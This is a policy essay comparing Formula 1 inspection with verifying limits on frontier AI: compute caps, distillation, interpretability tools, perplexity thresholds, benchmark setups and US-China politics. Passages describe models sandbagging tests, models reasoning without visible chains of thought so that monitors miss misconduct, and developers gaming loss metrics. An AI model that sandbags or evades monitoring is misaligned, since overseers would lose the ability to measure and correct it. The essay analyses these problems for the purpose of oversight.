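Even perfect metering would measure only how much processing went into a model. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 4.6 × 10²³ in three years. The 30,000 chips in the example could then complete the training in 11 hours, or 140 chips could complete it in the original 96 days. A spot check of 300 chips is good enough to detect the loss of 1,000 from a stock of 100,000, but it would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the loss of 140.

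The parties could lower the limit every year, as the FIA says it will revise its limits when simulation methods advance. But a lower limit applies to more people, so inspectors who began with a handful of companies would soon have to visit universities and ordinary businesses. A sixfold cut every year also leaves little time to negotiate each new limit.

A limit of 10²⁶ operations might already be too loose. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took far less, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Some of these were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, still thinks that compute may be the most important resource in AI development. This is compatible with the lower training figures because researchers need a lot of compute for the experiments that make training more efficient.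 A cap on all the computation a company's chips do in a year would therefore be more robust than a cap on single training runs, because it would also slow those experiments, and a developer would gain nothing by splitting one run into several.

Using a model is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score is falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on an exam in doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That 750-fold drop is far steeper than the average that Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated from five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. These are the costs of running models, not of training them, so their fall doesn't directly loosen a limit on training.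 But it does mean that anyone who had trained or stolen a forbidden model could run it on a few chips that no power meter would detect.

A developer can also acquire an ability without spending much compute. In distillation, the developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A compute limit would count the compute used to train the stronger model against that model's developer. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

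An AI agreement could count part of the compute used to train a teacher model toward the limit for a model distilled from it, just as the FIA counts simulations that an outside company passes on to a team toward that team's limit. This would be harder to check in AI because a distiller can pose as thousands of ordinary customers, whereas a Formula 1 team knows who its suppliers are, and because text doesn't reliably show which model produced it. The teacher model's developer would be best placed to detect distillation, since it can look for accounts that ask far more questions than any customer needs.

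### Why the weights don't reveal what a model can do

LDRA could find launch control in Benetton's source code because a programmer had written it there. Reading a language model's code would not reveal the model's abilities, because the code is fairly short, mostly multiplies the input by the weights, and can be almost the same for a weak model and a strong one.

A model's abilities are in its weights, which nobody wrote. If a model can find security flaws in software, no passage in the file describes how, because training has spread the ability over billions of numbers, most of which also help with unrelated tasks. An inspector with the whole file would have a harder task than one with the binary version of Benetton's program, which a patient engineer could have translated back into instructions for the car.

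Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers do. The UN Board judged in 2025 that its techniques were inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to another party. Since then, the leading teams have set less ambitious goals. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into comprehensible parts and describing how they interact. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). An outside inspector with a few weeks and a suspicious host can't expect to do better than these teams, which work for the companies that built the models.

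The partial tools are improving, though. One of them, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. It estimates how small changes in the model's internal activity would affect its output words, averages this over many texts, and uses the result to translate a pattern of activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activity into groups and largely discards those that give poor readings. They found that it recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but present this result as preliminary. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

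If used to check a capability limit, such a tool would have the same weakness as Benetton's demonstration to the FIA in July 1994. The tool shows what happens inside the model as it handles a particular input, so a forbidden ability won't show up unless someone supplies an input that calls for it. The FIA got around this problem by demanding the source code, but an AI model has no source code for an inspector to demand.

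The tools are more promising for catching misconduct as it happens. So far, developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. The FIA can require the signals in a car's log to show accurately what the driver did, but nobody yet knows how to make written reasoning an accurate record of a model's computation. A monitor that looks inside the model would therefore be valuable even if it missed a good deal of misconduct.

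One procedure from 1994 would work for AI almost unchanged. After the Benetton case, the FIA made teams number their programs so that inspectors could match the software on a car to the version they had examined. AI inspectors could use a short fingerprint calculated from a model's file of weights to confirm that the model serving customers is the one that passed the tests. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single number in the file, and inspectors would not need to understand how the model works. They would have to take the fingerprint on the machines that serve customers, and also record the standing instructions and tools that come with the model, because these affect what it can do.

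### A speed limit based on prediction

If inspectors can't read a model's abilities from its weights, they have to measure them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

Suppose that a model has to predict four words in turn, and that it gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its loss is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the minus signs removed:

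(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08 + 1.39) ÷ 4 = 1.39

Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is 4, which means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for a loss of 0.87 and a perplexity of 2.4.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models' losses on a collection of its internal source code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (which powered the first ChatGPT), 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further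 transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

These small differences accompany large changes in ability, which makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. By contrast, the FIA knew roughly how a 34 mm restrictor would affect a rally engine before it wrote the rule.

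On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they backed perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ", and that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it.

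Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit that moves only after a developer has demonstrated its safeguards could still hold a model back for years. But at present each developer would judge its own demonstration.

### Anthropic's objections

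Four days later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's loss figures in return. Kaplan praised loss as a research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

A limit on loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, 凤凰网科技 reports. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable model. According to the blog post, OpenAI's losses also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly.

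A developer could also deliberately make its loss look worse. Kaplan thinks changes to the training method could do this at almost no cost and without weakening the model. For instance, a developer might hold back some of the code in its training data until a later stage, so that the model did badly on a test of predicting code and caught up afterwards. The engine makers that rivals suspected in 2026 needed considerable ingenuity to get a low compression ratio when cold and a higher one when hot, but an AI developer might get the same effect by changing the order of its training data.

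Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. Formula 1 avoids a similar problem by rationing both wind tunnels and simulations, since a limit on wind tunnels alone would push teams towards simulations.

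Some of the faults in perplexity are easy to fix. Models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each developer splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 200-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 60. If one splits the passage into 50 tokens and the other into 40, their losses per token are 1.2 and 1.5, so the second looks worse. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.3 for both. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blog post reports a concern that OpenAI's published graph may not account for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. The blogger doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

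The test text should come from an outside body, and no developer should see it in advance. Formula 1 similarly added a meter that teams could not read after the suspicions about Ferrari's fuel flow. The UN Board describes a way to do this with AI, called confidential computing, which some recent chips support. The inspector supplies a secret test and the developer supplies a secret model. Both sides review the program that will run the test on the model, and neither learns anything except the score. The Board doubts that this would withstand every attack by a state, but it ought to be secure enough against companies.

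None of this would solve the problem of reinforcement learning. Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these measurements with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that for a time after training a new model, developers should not use models ahead of the public frontier to build stronger ones.

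Amodei proposes a ban on use, so an inspector would need records of what a developer's staff did with the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides some, with figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have. They could read the logs, but they might face the problem that defeated the FIA's ban on coaching by radio, when officials heard every word and still argued about its purpose. If an engineer asks a model to repair a program used in both ordinary products and training runs, it is hard to say whether the model is helping to build its successor. A rule about access would be easier to check, such as one that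 keeps the new model off the computers where the developer's staff train other models.

### One model, two scores

Testing the finished model, like measuring an engine hot, avoids Kaplan's first objection, because the score reflects both stages of training. But the score also depends on the test conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the result, which came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

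The setup is the software that presents each puzzle to the model and passes on its answers, and may help the model keep track of what it has tried. If an agreement had set a limit of 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been legal on one setup and illegal on the other. Developers usually look for the setup that brings out the most ability, because they publicise their best results, but under a limit they would prefer the one that brings out the least. Models may also sandbag, performing below their ability in a test.

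An AI agreement could apply its limit to the highest score anyone has obtained from a model with any setup, much as the FIA counts a simulation run in a faster mode as if the processor ran at its top speed. Rival developers would be well suited to search for that score, because they know the tricks for raising it and would gain from catching a competitor.

Under this rule, somebody could push a model over the limit months after its release by finding a better setup, without changing its weights. Formula 1 teams face a similar problem when the FIA tightens the test for flexible wings, but they can fit a new wing for the next race. A developer can't easily withdraw a model that customers depend on or that anyone can download.

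Inspectors could allow for later discoveries by setting the limit below the level they consider dangerous. The margin would probably have to be wide, because GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on this test differed by almost 30 points. The real difference in ability may be larger, since scores cannot exceed 100%. A margin of that size would hold back many models that posed no danger.

They could narrow it by comparing a model's test scores with its performance in ordinary work, much as IndyCar now checks race data for illegal use of push-to-pass. If a model failed to find security flaws in a test but regularly found them in a company's own software, the test score would understate its ability, whatever the reason. Inspectors could make this comparison before release, because developers commonly have their own staff use a new model first. Waiting for evidence from customers would defeat a limit meant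 to stop a dangerous model from being released.

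## Would AI developers and states accept inspection as racing teams do?

In 1994 Mosley advised manufacturers not to bring their code to a Formula 1 race if they thought it too secret to show. The teams gave in because they had nowhere else to race. AI inspectors would need similar access to data centres and unreleased models, but nobody can yet give every AI developer the same ultimatum.

### What racing has that AI lacks

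A racing team that refuses inspection can't compete, and its car is worth little anywhere else. An AI developer, however, can train and sell a model without joining any international scheme. It can even keep the model in-house and use it to help design better ones.

A competitor will accept inspection only if refusing would cost it more than the inspection and the limit it enforces. A Formula 1 team that refused would lose almost all its income, whereas an AI developer would lose only what a government decided to take away.

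Racing teams also need rivals to race against, and sponsors lose interest if they think the results are crooked, so even the leading team gains something from honest inspection. An AI developer would do very well if it drove all its rivals out of business, so it doesn't have the same reason to accept inspection.

The FIA both writes and enforces the rules, and SecJure compares it to a legislature combined with a regulator. No such body has authority over the United States and China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state that is careful with its own AI systems may still face the same hazards from other countries' systems, and will have weakened its own industry. Formula 1 teams don't have this worry, because a new FIA rule applies to all of them at once.

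Formula 1 has few entrants, and the FIA knows who they are. The same is roughly true of AI developers for now. According to Lawfare, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though this count evidently leaves out Chinese companies. The number of capable developers will grow as training gets cheaper.

Racing teams also bring their cars to the inspectors, at one circuit on a published date. Data centres are hard to move, but they are spread over many countries, and a foreign inspector needs the host government's permission to enter.

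A racing team that cheats risks losing future championships, which gives it a reason to comply. A developer that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead would not have that reason. The deterrent behind Formula 1's testing limits also weakens slightly late in a close season, when a team may care more about the current title than future ones.

Finally, racing officials can correct a wrong result after the race, as IndyCar did when it took away Newgarden's victory six weeks later and gave it to O'Ward. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and punishing the developer won't undo any harm the copies cause. Racing officials can't reverse a driver's death either, so the FIA requires cars to pass crash tests before they race. AI inspectors would likewise have to do their most important work before release, or even before training.

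### The case for copying Formula 1

Chatham House's *What can financial regulators learn from Formula 1?* (2026) is the best published argument for copying the FIA, though it is about banks. It describes how the FIA consults teams closely when drafting its rules and then enforces them rigorously. The FIA imposes some penalties during the race, its investigations are usually quick, and teams readily report each other.

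Chatham House says that detailed rules and inventions such as the titanium bar that protects a driver's head have made the sport much safer. It counts 12 drivers killed in races from 1970 to 1999 and one since 2000, a fall from 0.4 deaths a year to about 0.04. Financial regulators usually accept some risk because they assume the financial system couldn't do its job without it. The article suggests that they test this assumption. They could collect far more data from banks, and impose more varied penalties faster and with fewer grounds for appeal.

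The article also notes that the FIA blocks some kinds of innovation and directs the teams' money towards others, such as sustainable fuels. Formula 1 cars are slower than engineers could make them, yet large manufacturers still pay to take part.

An AI regulator on this model would monitor data centres continuously and could halt a training run within hours. It might hold back systems that automate AI research but leave developers free to compete on medical ones. Formula 1's history suggests that companies with valuable secrets can tolerate such intrusion. Teams that said in 1994 they could not release their source code soon handed it over, and they now race with a computer they don't control.

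Chatham House concedes that financial regulators may say they already do many of these things and that international competition, lobbying and limited resources prevent them from doing more. These constraints apply at least as strongly to AI. AI developers can threaten to move to a country with looser rules, an option Formula 1 teams don't have within their sport. Formula 1's safety record is also less encouraging than it looks, because the FIA learned a great deal from fatal accidents. AI regulators can't rely on learning from accidents if a single one might be catastrophic.

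Few people seem to have compared AI rules with sport directly. Ivey Business School's *In the AI race the best brakes win* (2026) likens a company's AI governance to the brakes that let a Formula 1 driver go faster, but a board governs only its own company, whereas the FIA governs competing teams. In *FAIR* (2025), several people involved in programming contests suggested learning from chess, which separates human play from computer-assisted play and uses random audits. They were concerned with contestants who use AI, which is a different problem from limiting AI developers.

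Writers on AI agreements usually look to international organisations rather than sport. *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies, some modelled on the UN's climate panel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on chemical weapons inspections and banks' checks on their customers. These precedents are better guides to dealing with states, but sports officials have more experience of inspecting commercial rivals every week or two.

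### The case against

An inspector who can keep a model off the market has great power over its developer. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that a government able to block developers' revenue could extract concessions from them. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict speech. The FIA has comparable power over teams and has sometimes used it in secret, as in its settlement with Ferrari, but the worst it can do is spoil a championship. More than a billion people use AI, so a government that chose which models they could use would influence what they read.

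Inspection also puts secrets at risk. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas a rival that obtained Benetton's source code would still have had to build a car. States have secrets to protect too, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Tests that hide the model from the inspector would reduce the risk but not remove it.

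In 1994 the FIA could hire LDRA, a company with no stake in the championship. An inspector that both the United States and China considered neutral would be much harder to find. Doping control shows some of the difficulty, because governments help run it and have sometimes cheated. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials swapped athletes' urine samples for clean ones at the testing laboratory. The United States later withheld its dues from the World Anti-Doping Agency in a dispute over how the agency handled Chinese swimmers' positive tests.

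### What American developers already accept

In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. Just Security noted that it cites no statute that would permit one, and expected the courts to block any attempt to impose a licence without such authority.

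On 12 June the Commerce Department instead used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

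The legal basis for the action against Anthropic was doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the framework "a licensing system in disguise" and concluded that companies that refused the tests would probably face retaliation. It considered the framework worse than formal licensing because companies can hardly trace or dispute informal decisions. The liberal Center for American Progress also considered the framework voluntary in name only, and noted that the administration reportedly completed it in early August but declined to publish it.

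American developers have therefore accepted something like scrutineering for much the same reason as racing teams, because a company that refuses may be unable to sell its product. But the FIA publishes its rules and tests, and a disqualified team can appeal. Rozenshtein, a law professor, described the government's letter to Anthropic as "standardless" and based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. At least one leading developer, Anthropic, objects mainly to inspection without rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month for letting the government block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, provided there were safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

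Lawfare has also published a proposal for a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. This is the proposal most like the FIA, with the advantage that the law would require developers to belong. Its weakness is that established companies could write rules that suited them and burdened newcomers, so the government would have to use its power to approve or change the rules.

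### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", which fits better with his administration's heavy intervention at home. With either wording, he is unlikely to accept an international inspectorate.

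At the same talks, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The James Madison Institute says the Chinese government can veto AI products in China and decide what they are allowed to output. China may still refuse to let foreigners inspect its companies, even though it inspects them closely itself.

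The US and Chinese governments have been talking since Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observed that Beijing had announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of that summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

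On 19 November Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Compliance would be very hard to check, because neither side is likely to let the other watch its commanders at work. An officer who approved everything the software proposed might satisfy the wording of the agreement while defeating its purpose.

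None of this amounts to mutual inspection. The nearest official proposal concerns nuclear weapons. In *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. If China agreed, the two countries would gain some practice in inspecting each other. But a negotiated visit would give inspectors much less freedom than the FIA delegate, who can order any check at any time.

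Researchers have proposed ways to inspect AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties don't trust each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Chinese and Western researchers, discusses checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It acknowledges that putting these checks into practice would require more research, testing and talks with officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries start more modestly, by sharing information about emerging threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities.

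Some developers want such tools too. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. But supporting research commits a company to very little, and the limits Altman and Brockman proposed in November did not include an inspector.

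### What could refusal cost?

An inspection scheme for AI would need a penalty to take the place of exclusion from the championship. Losing government contracts looks like the weakest candidate. Rozenshtein reported that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and that the company was still fighting the decision in court in June. By November, according to Business Standard, it was making a record $81.3 billion stock market listing, so a large developer can evidently survive a serious dispute with an important customer.

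Insurers could refuse to cover developers that rejected inspection. This works in shipping, where insurers generally expect an independent classification society to have inspected a ship, and uninsured ships have trouble entering ports. But AI insurers have no long record of losses to set prices from, a rich developer could bear ordinary losses itself, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

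Loss of a market is a much stronger threat, as the American government showed in June. It works best on companies that earn most of their money in the country making the threat. *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2025) would apply it internationally through APIs, the connections that let other companies' software use a model. Developers would register these connections with a new international body, which could revoke access if the developers broke its principles. Bayer concedes that developers could avoid this by using unregistered connections or running models in closed systems. The penalty would also have little effect on a developer that kept its most dangerous model for its own research.

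Access to chips is the closest equivalent to a place on the starting grid, because no developer can train a leading model without them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which only certified developers from participating countries could use large amounts of computing power. No supplier could quickly cut off a developer that owns its data centres, but the developer would still need new chips.

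The United States already withholds chips from China. In November the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, and the Commerce Department had just issued a rule to stop them from using American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If he is right about the reason, the threat of withholding chips will weaken as Chinese chips improve.

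The FIA excludes teams that refuse inspection and admits those that accept it, but the United States denies its best chips to Chinese developers whether or not they would let inspectors in. Its chip controls therefore give those developers no reason to accept inspection. To give them one, the United States would have to sell better chips to developers that accepted. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip controls out of the September talks.

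Some international agreements already reward countries that join. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the international bodies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons help their members with peaceful uses of the technology. Chips in an inspected data centre would be a similar reward, and other countries could monitor them far more closely than smuggled chips. In return, the United States would have to accept a stronger competitor. Bessent argued in November that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That position leaves little room for such a bargain.
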